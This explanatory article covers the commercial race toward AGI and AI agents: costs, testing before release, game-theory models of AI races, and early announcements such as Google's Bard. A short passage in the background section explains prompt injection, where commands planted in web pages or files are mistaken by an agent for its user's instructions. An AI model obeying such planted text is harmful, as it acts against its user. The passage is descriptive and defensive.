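# The race to artificial general intelligence and the business of announcing AI agents

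## Background: AGI, AI agents and testing before release

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most work. Several American and Chinese companies say they aim to build it. They also compete to sell AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions. Both efforts are very expensive, and companies that arrive early seem to have an advantage. Critics argue that this pushes companies to announce products that do not yet work and to release others without proper testing. The companies mostly dispute this, and some have held models back.

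### Terms

The companies do not agree on what AGI is. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines it in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it more loosely, as systems "generally smarter than humans". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a stricter definition from Google's cloud division, under which AGI can perform any intellectual task a human can. A model that did most paid office work might meet OpenAI's charter definition but fail Google's because of a single task it could not do. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the September 2026 briefing on the model GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported, but there was no shared standard for judging the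 claim. The term has also had a contractual meaning in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, files or other software. When Astra works as an agent, it takes an instruction in ordinary language and fills in web forms, updates customer records or edits spreadsheets through the same screens a person would use. It does this in a loop. The model takes in the instruction and the current state of the screen and produces an action, such as a click. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model produces the next action from everything so far. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent only if it can make at least three such tool calls without step-by-step instructions.

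The loop is also why agents need tests that chatbots do not. An agent can send an email or spend money by mistake. Web pages and files enter the same stream of text as the user's request, so an attacker can plant a command in them that the agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. This is called prompt injection.

An agent platform is a product that businesses or developers use to build, run and manage their own agents. For example, an office worker can use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build an agent that answers staff questions from company documents.

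An evaluation is a test of what a model or agent can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. OSWorld, for example, tests ability by giving an agent tasks on a real computer desktop. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld's second version, compared with 65.7% for the company's previous model. A test of safeguards might count how often an agent follows planted instructions.

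Developers publish such results in a system card, which Google calls a model card, a report on a model or product's capabilities, tests and risks. In its March 2023 card for GPT-4, OpenAI described how more than 50 outside experts had probed the model. A safety framework is a developer's own written rules on which dangers to test for and what to do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued one of the earliest, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stronger security and safeguards as models grew more capable. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models, usually with access the developer grants voluntarily. One prominent evaluator is METR, a Californian non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

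### The competitors

| Company | What it sells in AI | What else pays the bills |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT subscriptions, metered access to its GPT models, agents for coding and computer use | Mostly investors |
| Anthropic | Metered access to its Claude models, subscriptions, the coding agent Claude Code | Mostly investors |
| Google (Alphabet) | Gemini models, in its own apps and through Google Cloud | Advertising |
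| Microsoft | Copilot assistants in Office and Windows, Copilot Studio, its own and other firms' models on the Azure cloud | Software licences, cloud services |
| Amazon | Its own and other firms' models on Amazon Web Services, the Alexa assistant | Retail, cloud services, advertising |
| Meta | The Meta AI assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp | Advertising |
| Apple | Siri and the Apple Intelligence features on its devices | Phones, computers, services |
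| xAI (part of SpaceX) | The Grok chatbot and models | SpaceX's rockets and satellite internet |
| Alibaba, ByteDance | Qwen and Doubao models, through apps and their own clouds | Online retail; advertising |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Metered access to models whose weights anyone can download | Parent company or investors |

A late model hurts some of these companies more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on revenue from their models, while Apple can sell phones with a mediocre assistant for years. Some of the companies also have financial ties to one another. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models to their own cloud customers (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). In one quarter of 2026, Amazon booked more income from its Anthropic stake than from its advertising business. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also rents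 computing power to Anthropic. A good launch by Anthropic therefore threatens Google's Gemini but benefits Google's cloud business.

### How agents earn money

Consumers mostly pay by subscription. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts the basic paid Claude plan at $20 a month. Businesses often buy per-seat licences, which charge a fixed sum for each employee. Microsoft launched its Office assistant for companies in 2023 at $30 per person per month. Developers and larger customers pay per token, a fragment of text a few characters long, with separate prices for input and output. Customers can also run a model on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's machines, and the cloud company then earns money from the computing, regardless of who made the model.

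Metered pricing makes agents attractive to sell. *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the price of the mid-range model Claude Sonnet 5 as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At that price, a chat question of 1,000 tokens with a 500-token answer brings in 0.7 cents. An agent that worked through 200 steps, taking in 50,000 tokens of instructions, files and earlier results and producing 1,000 tokens at each step, would use 10 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens. That would bring in $22, about three thousand times as much. The figures are only illustrative, and developers give discounts for text the model has already processed, but even a much smaller multiple would change the business. Anthropic earns more as agents take more steps because each step uses more tokens, as the analyst Rolfes explained in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

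Under a flat subscription, by contrast, a long task costs the developer more and earns nothing extra. Rolfes expects subscriptions to disappear for this or a similar reason. Businesses that pay by consumption already provided about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Those customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that some had begun to look at cheaper models by June 2026. It put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI but warned that the lead could be fleeting. A developer with such customers has a clear commercial reason to respond quickly when a rival releases a better agent.

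### What the companies spent in 2026

In a 2019 statement that Willison (2026) found in the company's old web pages, OpenAI said that its research needed a lot of capital for computing power. It said the obvious way to cover the cost was to build a product, but that this "would mean changing our focus". It chose to license technology to Microsoft instead, and launched ChatGPT three years later.

The sums have since grown much larger. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the companies' planned capital spending for 2026, mostly on data centres and chips: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the total for the first four is nearly three times the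 level of two years earlier. In the third quarter, all five companies except Microsoft had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in.

Much of the money for later years is already promised. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future commitments at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the cloud company Oracle. 凤凰网's *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese news site, breaks the figure into about $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet alone accounts for over $1 trillion, almost eight times its total a year earlier. The overall figure isn't comparable to one year's revenue, because some of the leases run for 30 years and some of the commitments have nothing to do with AI (Meta's share includes consumer headsets).

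Companies that spend more than they earn need other sources of money. In mid-2026, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion. In October, Meta announced a $95 billion offering to pay for AI, including about $60 billion in new non-voting shares (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*).

Anthropic owns few data centres, but its infrastructure contracts put it under pressure to raise revenue. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the prospectus for the company's share offering lists infrastructure deals worth $630 billion, of which 70%, or about $441 billion, cannot be cancelled. The fixed commitments equal about nine and a half years of revenue at the pace of the second quarter of 2026. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. It told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

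But none of these companies was short of cash when it made these plans. Anthropic had positive free cash flow in the first half of 2026 and well over $100 billion in the bank. Alphabet's cloud revenue had risen 82%, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026). The spending gives executives a strong motive to keep releasing products and impressing investors, but it does not prove that any of them cut a test for that reason.

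### From finished training to launch

Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, all follow roughly the same order of steps when they release a model, though the details differ.

A developer first trains a model on a large body of text, then on tasks and feedback, and saves intermediate versions along the way. Testers often start on one of these versions while training continues. This can save weeks, but it makes the results less certain to apply to the final model, since later training may change what the model can do.

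Staff then run the internal evaluations in the safety framework, which test, for instance, whether the model gives real help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. They also try to coax it into misbehaving, and for an agent they plant hostile instructions in web pages. An OSWorld task took Astra roughly 40 minutes, but automated tests like this can be sped up because a developer can run hundreds of copies side by side. Human probing is harder to speed up, since an expert may need days just to learn how to get the best out of an unfamiliar model. A hurried test tends to miss abilities the model has, which is more dangerous than overestimating them. The tempting ways to cut back on testing at this stage are to spend fewer days on it, make fewer attempts per task, and reuse results from the previous model.

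Outside evaluators get access next or at the same time. The developer usually decides how long they have and how thoroughly they may examine the model, for example whether they can test it with its safeguards switched off. A company that cuts their time from several weeks to several days can still truthfully announce that outsiders tested the model.

Next the developer adds safeguards. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, adds filters that block dangerous exchanges, and makes an agent ask the user before it pays for something or sends a message. The developer should then test the model again with the safeguards on, because the public will use that version and the safeguards may fail. Of the shortcuts a developer could take in testing, skipping this second round is probably the hardest for an outsider to spot.

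Executives or a safety committee compare the results with the framework's thresholds and decide whether to release the product, and staff write the system card. A late card doesn't necessarily mean less testing, but it leaves customers and researchers using the product before they can check what the developer found. Companies often launch in steps. OpenAI gave Astra first to business customers in a restricted programme and promised it to ordinary subscribers within days. Some companies label a product "preview" or "experimental" and keep testing it after public release. This can be an excuse, but because some faults only show up in real use, it can also be good practice if the early group is small and the company can still withdraw the product.

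### The criticism, and what would count as evidence for it

Felstead makes the usual criticism that AI companies may "run a race to the bottom", giving up safety for the sake of the next product. This can happen without anyone being reckless, because a company that waits alone loses customers, even if every company might prefer that all of them test for longer. In its own charter, OpenAI worries about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promises to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI also makes the standard defence there, arguing that it must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turns out because advocacy alone would not be enough. Felstead grants that safety can pay if customers ask for it or companies fear costly regulation.

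Whether a particular launch supports the criticism depends on four questions.

- What ties the date to a rival? An internal message or a schedule that moved after a competitor's announcement is good evidence. A journalist's remark about timing is weak evidence.
- What testing or spending did the company give up? The comparison has to be with something definite: its earlier practice, its published framework, or what its own testers asked for.
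- What did the company reply? Better tools really can make a shorter test as good as a longer one, and a company that makes this argument should be able to show it.
- What happened afterwards? Harm after launch suggests that the tests missed something, though thorough tests miss things too, and a quiet year may be luck.

The first question needs particular care because rival launches often fall close together. Google and Microsoft both hold their main developer conferences in May and set the dates months ahead. AI developers buy new chips from the same few suppliers, so they tend to finish large training runs in the same season. Chance explains much of the remaining overlap. Suppose nine companies each make six notable launches a year on random days. Even if no company reacts to another, any given launch has about a 60% chance of falling within three days of a rival's.

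A company can time a release deliberately without rushing it. It can hold a finished product for two weeks and release it on the morning of a competitor's event to take press coverage from it, without giving up any testing. Conversely, a team that skips its last round of tests because it fears a rival will launch first may release its product in a week when no other company does.

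## How economists model a race between AI developers

Economists use game theory to study the pressure to cut testing. They work out what each firm would choose when its profit depends on what other firms choose. Their models of AI races show which conditions would make a race dangerous, though they do not measure how real companies behave. Observers can then look for those conditions in actual launches.

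### Two firms and a launch date

Suppose two firms are about to launch competing agents in a market that will yield $100 million of profit. Each can test fully or launch early. If they make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one launches early, it takes 80% of the market. Each early launch also causes accidents that put customers off agents in general, costing both firms $10 million each. The table shows one firm's profit in millions of dollars.

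| | Rival tests fully | Rival launches early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests fully | 50 | 10 |
| Firm launches early | 70 | 30 |

Each firm makes $20 million more by launching early than by testing, whatever its rival does, so both launch early and make $30 million each. If both had tested, each would have made $50 million. Neither firm can secure that $50 million on its own, because a firm that tests while its rival launches makes only $10 million.

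The table leaves out the people harmed in the accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this kind of gap a market failure, because the cost of developing the product does not include its full cost to society.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, used a table like this to ask when AI companies would cooperate on safety. They found that cooperation is more likely when firms trust each other, gain a lot if they are all careful and lose a lot if they all rush. It is also more likely when a careful firm loses little if its rival cheats, and the rival gains little by cheating.

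Trust doesn't help in the example above, because a firm earns more by launching early even if its rival is certain to test. But suppose customers leave a firm that skipped its tests when a tested product is on sale. The lone early launcher now makes $45 million instead of $70 million, and the lone tester makes $20 million instead of $10 million. Each firm then does best by copying the other. Testing is the better choice if a firm thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to test, so a believable promise to test could change the outcome. Real companies also compete over repeated launches, which makes cooperation easier because a firm that cheats can expect retaliation.

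### Racing to the precipice

In the two-firm example, both firms are equally good at building agents. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that differ in ability and examines what happens when they know how they compare. Most later work on AI races refers to this model.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, with all values equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly determines who wins when µ is large, but a team can win by taking fewer precautions when µ is small.

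A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, two teams race with µ = 2 and e = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start out completely safe, with an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it also adds a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain, so both teams stay completely safe and the risk of disaster is zero.

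If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, its best choice is to set its safety level at half its capability (s = c/2). A strong team with a capability of 1.5 picks a safety level of 0.75, while a weak one with 0.5 picks 0.25. Taking a risk does the weak team little expected harm, because its lack of precautions only matters if it wins, and it will probably lose. On average, the winner causes a disaster one time in three.

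If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the result depends on how far ahead the leader is. Suppose it leads by 0.2. If it chooses a safety level above 0.2, the rival can overtake it by dropping all precautions. The leader therefore chooses 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. A team with a lead of 1 or more can be completely safe without being overtaken. When teams draw their capabilities at random, small leads are common and the average risk is 42%.

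The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues also show how hostility and extra teams affect the chance of disaster, which the table gives for µ = 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more information makes the race more dangerous because a team that doesn't know where it stands has to assume it is average. Teams that know they are behind take more risks, and so do leaders that know a rival is close.

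This result depends on the strong assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) let luck affect who wins as well. Rivals then cut more corners if they learn they are close together and fewer if they learn they are far apart. Shared knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead almost guarantees victory. AI companies publish benchmark scores with most launches, so they have a fair idea of where they stand, but whether that makes them reckless depends on how much a small lead helps them win.

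There is some evidence that people behave as the models suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on volunteers who chose between safe and unsafe development in a simple race game. Their position in the race and their rivals' earlier moves shaped their choices. Once these were taken into account, the volunteers' general appetite for risk, measured separately, did not significantly predict unsafe choices. The finding comes from exploratory analysis, and companies with boards and lawyers may behave differently from volunteers in a game. Still, it suggests that replacing a bold chief executive with a cautious one might make less difference than one would hope.

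### Why firms might race at a loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model each firm as dividing limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

One model divides a fixed pool of resources among more and more firms. As the number of firms grows, a larger share of the pool goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives goes up. A likely reason is that a firm's safety work is only useful if that firm reaches AGI first, which becomes less likely with every new rival.

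They also find a critical number of firms below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they race anyway. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do so "because other firms are racing." A firm that dropped out would give up its chance of the prize and would still suffer from any catastrophe a rival caused.

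In this model, a rule that binds every firm could raise profits as well as lower the risk, which would explain why some executives warn about AGI and ask for regulation while they keep building it. The model also complicates proposals to restrict computing power. Extra resources always speed up AGI, but when there are only a few firms, they can also lower the risk because firms spend some of them on safety.

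Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the idea further in a model first posted in December 2025. Two players can each deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. It is safe with probability π. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D, no matter who built it. If the second player gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
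- coming second: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. The player deploys whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the AGI is 80% likely to be safe, and a disaster would cost each player $100 billion. Each player will deploy if the AGI is worth more than $12.5 billion, but it must be worth $37.5 billion for the player to break even on average. If it is worth $20 billion, deploying first loses $14 billion on average and coming second loses $20 billion, so the player deploys. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If the cost of a disaster doubles, the upper threshold rises to $62.5 billion and the lower one stays the same, so players deploy at an expected loss over a wider range of values.

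The race gets worse when a developer believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own AGI would be 80% safe and its rival's only 70%. By deploying first, it expects to reduce the expected loss from a $100 billion disaster by $10 billion. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so it would deploy even an AGI with almost no commercial value. The argument in OpenAI's charter for staying at the cutting edge has a similar structure.

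Tan suggests placing liability only on the player that deployed, which would stop the disaster term from cancelling. Tan also suggests sharing the prize, which would make being first less urgent. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the second player gets 40% of the prize.

The weak point is the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If waiting made the rival more likely to wait, the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who look at the choice before the race begins. In their model, restraint is stable if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of going first.

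### Gan's estimate of how much a race speeds things up

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between a race and an agreed pace. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs go through this period at the same time. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research that makes models more capable, uses another 5% for safety research, and serves customers with the rest. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

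Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn, but labs also spend longer running dangerous models. Gan combines these effects in "the value of a month", the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. When labs put half their computing power into capability research, the value of a month is about 8.3%.

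Whether anyone accepts the extra month depends on what it costs them.

1. Under a common rule, all three labs arrive a month later and none loses ground to the others. The only cost is that profits come later, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. The labs would accept any month of delay worth more than that.
2. A lab that slows down alone bears the full cost of its own delay but lowers the danger by only a third as much. It needs three times the benefit, or 0.75%. Gan calls this the hazard externality, because each lab ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others.
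3. The lab also becomes less likely to win the commercial prize, which makes up half of the total value at stake. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The fear of losing the prize adds 7.5 percentage points, so a racing lab accepts a month of delay only if it is worth about 8.3%.

A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety benefit per month as the industry would under a common rule.

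| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk to 53.6% in a race and 4.1% under a common rule. Racing labs offset part of the benefit by putting more into capability research.

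The contest for the prize and the hazard externality make each other worse, so it is hard to say how much of the danger comes from each. If Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule disappears. If Gan removes the externality first, the risk falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

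The inputs of 18 months and 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that labs in the model would choose exactly that share. The results therefore describe an assumed race rather than a measured one. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no contest of any strength makes labs choose the assumed speed.

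The common rule is also extreme, because it practically stops capability research by limiting it to 0.06% of computing power. The model doesn't count what customers lose by waiting almost six years for better AI. The version with a 12-month limit is closer to what a government might consider, but it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

The results about one lab acting alone depend less on the exact percentages. If one lab slows to the agreed pace, its two rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one under the common rule. For a similar reason, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments from September 2026, not to change the speed of the race.

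### When firms can keep to a slower pace

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a fixed research share. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, and each can see what the other is doing.

In one model, safety knowledge improves at a constant rate g, which is slower than the maximum speed of AI development, set at 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. The further it moves above that level, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm can race at full speed or pace itself by advancing at rate g.

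A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how the danger compares with two thresholds, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

- If the danger is below 0.5, pacing cannot last. Each firm would gain by racing even if its rival kept to the slower pace forever.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable. At 0.9, two level firms would each earn about 16% more by pacing than by racing. But a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens does best to race too.
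- Above 1, racing by both firms is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

A greater danger therefore makes restraint easier, the opposite of what Tan found. In Tan's model, one deployment ends the game, so holding back achieves nothing, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm that slows down can watch whether its rival does the same and start racing again if it doesn't. Developing AI over several years seems closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, though a final decision to deploy an AGI might be closer to Tan's.

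Secrecy makes restraint harder. Companies often use a model internally before they release it, and rivals may not know how good it is. A firm could race in secret during that time and build a lead before anyone responded. When the danger is in the middle range and never goes above the upper threshold, firms keep pacing themselves only if the delay between building a model and deploying it is short enough.

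This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing more about rivals raises the danger. In their model, teams choose a safety level only once, so the information can only change how much risk they take. If firms can respond to each other over time, the same information lets them catch a rival that breaks its word.

### How competition can reward safety

All these models assume that safety costs a firm more than it brings in, which isn't true in many industries. Askell and colleagues point out that customers pay less for a product they think is dangerous, that a bad accident damages a firm's reputation, and that courts and regulators can make the firm pay.

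If courts in the two-firm example charge every early launcher $25 million for the harm it causes, a firm that launches early earns $45 million when its rival tests and $5 million when its rival also launches early. A firm that tests earns $50 million and $10 million in the same cases, so both firms test without any agreement between them. Any charge above $20 million would have the same effect.

Drug companies also want to reach the market quickly, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They also accept that arriving first may be worth less than race models assume, because a later company can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

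*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how competition can increase spending on safety. In its model, one developer supplies AI to several firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. When the chatbot gives bad advice, the agency loses reputation or is fined. An agency that invests in a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so it has a stronger reason to invest than if the agencies planned together to maximise their total profit. For three agencies with moderately similar services, Tsoy's formulas imply that a given reduction in accident costs is worth about 1.7 times as much to a single agency as to the whole industry.

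The developer has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. Its safety work benefits all the agencies, but it recovers only part of that value through its fees, so it may invest too little. Stronger competition can also reduce total safety spending by leaving the agencies with less profit to invest. Tsoy considers only ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks.

Askell and colleagues doubted that the usual incentives would be enough for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and many of the people it might harm are not customers. A very large disaster could cost more than the company could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent against the worst harms. Their main conclusion was that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety.

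The two sides mostly have different kinds of harm in mind. If an agent sends a company's files to an attacker, the company is likely to notice eventually and can leave, so competition should help prevent this kind of harm. Competition does much less to protect a stranger whose bank is hacked with the help of a model the stranger never bought.

### What real launches can test

Most of these models deal with catastrophe or AGI, but most AI launches since 2023 have put money, private data or reputations at risk. The same incentives may still apply on a smaller scale, and the models imply different behavior by companies.

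| Model | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Companies cut testing most when they know a rival is close, and a clear leader tests properly | Clear leaders cut tests, or close rivals keep them |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | As strong rivals enter, companies shift resources from safety to speed | Safety's share of spending holds steady or rises as rivals enter |
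| Gan | When one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down much less | Rivals match one company's delay without a binding rule |
| Tan | Warnings of severe danger don't delay deployment | A company with close rivals holds back a valuable model because it is dangerous |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Companies slow down together if the danger is high enough, and secrecy makes this harder | Companies keep racing although they agree that the danger is severe and can see each other's progress |
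| Askell and colleagues | Companies fix faults that hurt paying customers sooner than faults that hurt other people | Companies keep selling products with serious faults that customers know about |

A company's reasons matter as much as its actions in these tests. A developer might hold back a model because the model is dangerous, because the company lacks the chips to serve it, or because it isn't good enough to sell. Only the first reason would count against Tan.

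## Announcements before the product was ready: Bard, Bing and Siri

A company that fears a rival can announce a product before it works, or release one before testing is finished. In February 2023, Google announced its chatbot Bard six weeks before the public could use it. A day later, Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, and within days had to explain the chatbot's strange behaviour. Apple showed a new version of its assistant Siri in June 2024 and delivered it 27 months later.

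### Why companies announce early

When a company publicly announces a product that customers can't use yet, economists call it a preannouncement. Its main purpose is to stop customers from buying something else in the meantime. Suppose a business needs an AI assistant for the next three years and can't afford to switch once it has chosen one. One company already sells an assistant that would be worth $10,000 a month to the business. A rival is developing a better one that would be worth $14,000 a month.

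| The business's choice | Months of use | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the rival's assistant now | 36 | $360,000 |
| Wait, and the better one arrives in 6 months | 30 | $420,000 |
| Wait, and the better one arrives in 18 months | 18 | $252,000 |

If the business hears nothing, it buys the rival's product. If the developer promises the better assistant in six months and the business believes it, the business waits. If the assistant then takes 18 months, the business ends up $108,000 worse off than if it had ignored the announcement. If the business thinks six and 18 months are the only possibilities, it should wait only when six months is more than 64% likely.

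A company that often misses its dates can therefore no longer hold customers with a promise. The computer industry uses the word "vaporware" for products that companies announce but deliver very late or never. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) treats announcements of future products as "cheap talk", meaning statements that cost nothing to make, and shows that customers can still learn something about a product's quality from them when the company has a reputation to protect.

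Early announcements matter more for products that become more valuable as more people use compatible ones. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) point out that the first people to adopt a new standard bear most of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else. A large group of existing users can therefore keep an inferior product in use, and everyone who buys it while the new one is in development makes that group larger. Announcing the new product early persuades some of these buyers to wait, which can help it succeed when it would otherwise have failed.

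This effect was probably weak for Bard, since one person gains little when others use the same chatbot. It is likely stronger for the agent platforms that companies launched later, because a business that has built dozens of agents with one company's tools can't easily move them. Outside developers also have to decide early which platform to write software for.

Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2007) describe preannouncements as signals to competitors and investors as well as customers. Investors may fund a product they expect to succeed, and a competitor may decide that the market is taken. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* examines how this can tempt an established company to make a false product announcement. An announcement can also backfire if a competitor speeds up its own work in response.

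Missed dates are common even among honest companies. Bayus, Jain and Rao, in *Truth or Consequences* (2001), studied 123 important software products that companies announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, and 47% of them arrived more than three months late. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) looked at 101 companies that missed a launch date and found that announcing the delay cost them 5.25% of their market value on average. A company that is behind in a race may still accept that risk, because it could lose customers immediately if it stays silent, while a delay would hurt it only later.

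### Google announces Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. Less than a month later, Google's management declared a "code red", according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023). Google made most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and people who got answers from a chatbot might stop searching. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved several teams to AI products, and the company planned to unveil 20 of them during 2023.

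*An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023) announced Bard on 6 February. "Trusted testers" would try it first, and the public would get it "in the coming weeks". Bard used a small version of LaMDA, a language model Google had presented two years earlier. This version needed less computing power, so Google could serve more people and collect more feedback.

The technology writer John Gruber (2023) commented the same day that Google might secretly be far ahead of OpenAI. In an update, he wrote of the "AI vaporware" Google had announced in recent years, "Ship a real product or shut up." Google's earlier announcements had made this one less believable, much as the theory predicts.

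Microsoft held its Bing event on Tuesday. On Wednesday, shortly before Google's presentation, Reuters reported an error in an advertisement for Bard. In it, someone asked which discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope they could explain to a nine-year-old. One of Bard's answers was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but a European telescope in Chile had done that in 2004.

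Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value that day, and its shares fell by as much as 9%. *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, by Coulter and Bensinger of Reuters, attributed the fall to both the error and Google's presentation. The presentation disappointed investors because it gave no details of how or when Bard would become part of the search engine, while Microsoft had already released a version of Bing with a chatbot. Nobody can say how much of the loss each cause accounts for, so the fall doesn't show whether investors mainly wanted Google to be more careful or to move faster.

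The analyst Gil Luria told Reuters that Google had been "scrambling" to catch up and had rushed the announcement. Google replied that the error showed the importance of "a rigorous testing process", which it was starting that week with its trusted testers. The company had therefore advertised Bard before this outside testing began. Pichai's post used the same telescope question as an example, and an employee could have caught the mistake in a few minutes without outside testers.

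Google announced Bard one day before Microsoft announced its new Bing, but the timing is only weak evidence that Google picked the date because of Microsoft. Google's "code red" is better evidence that competition drove the project, because Pichai reassigned staff in response to ChatGPT.

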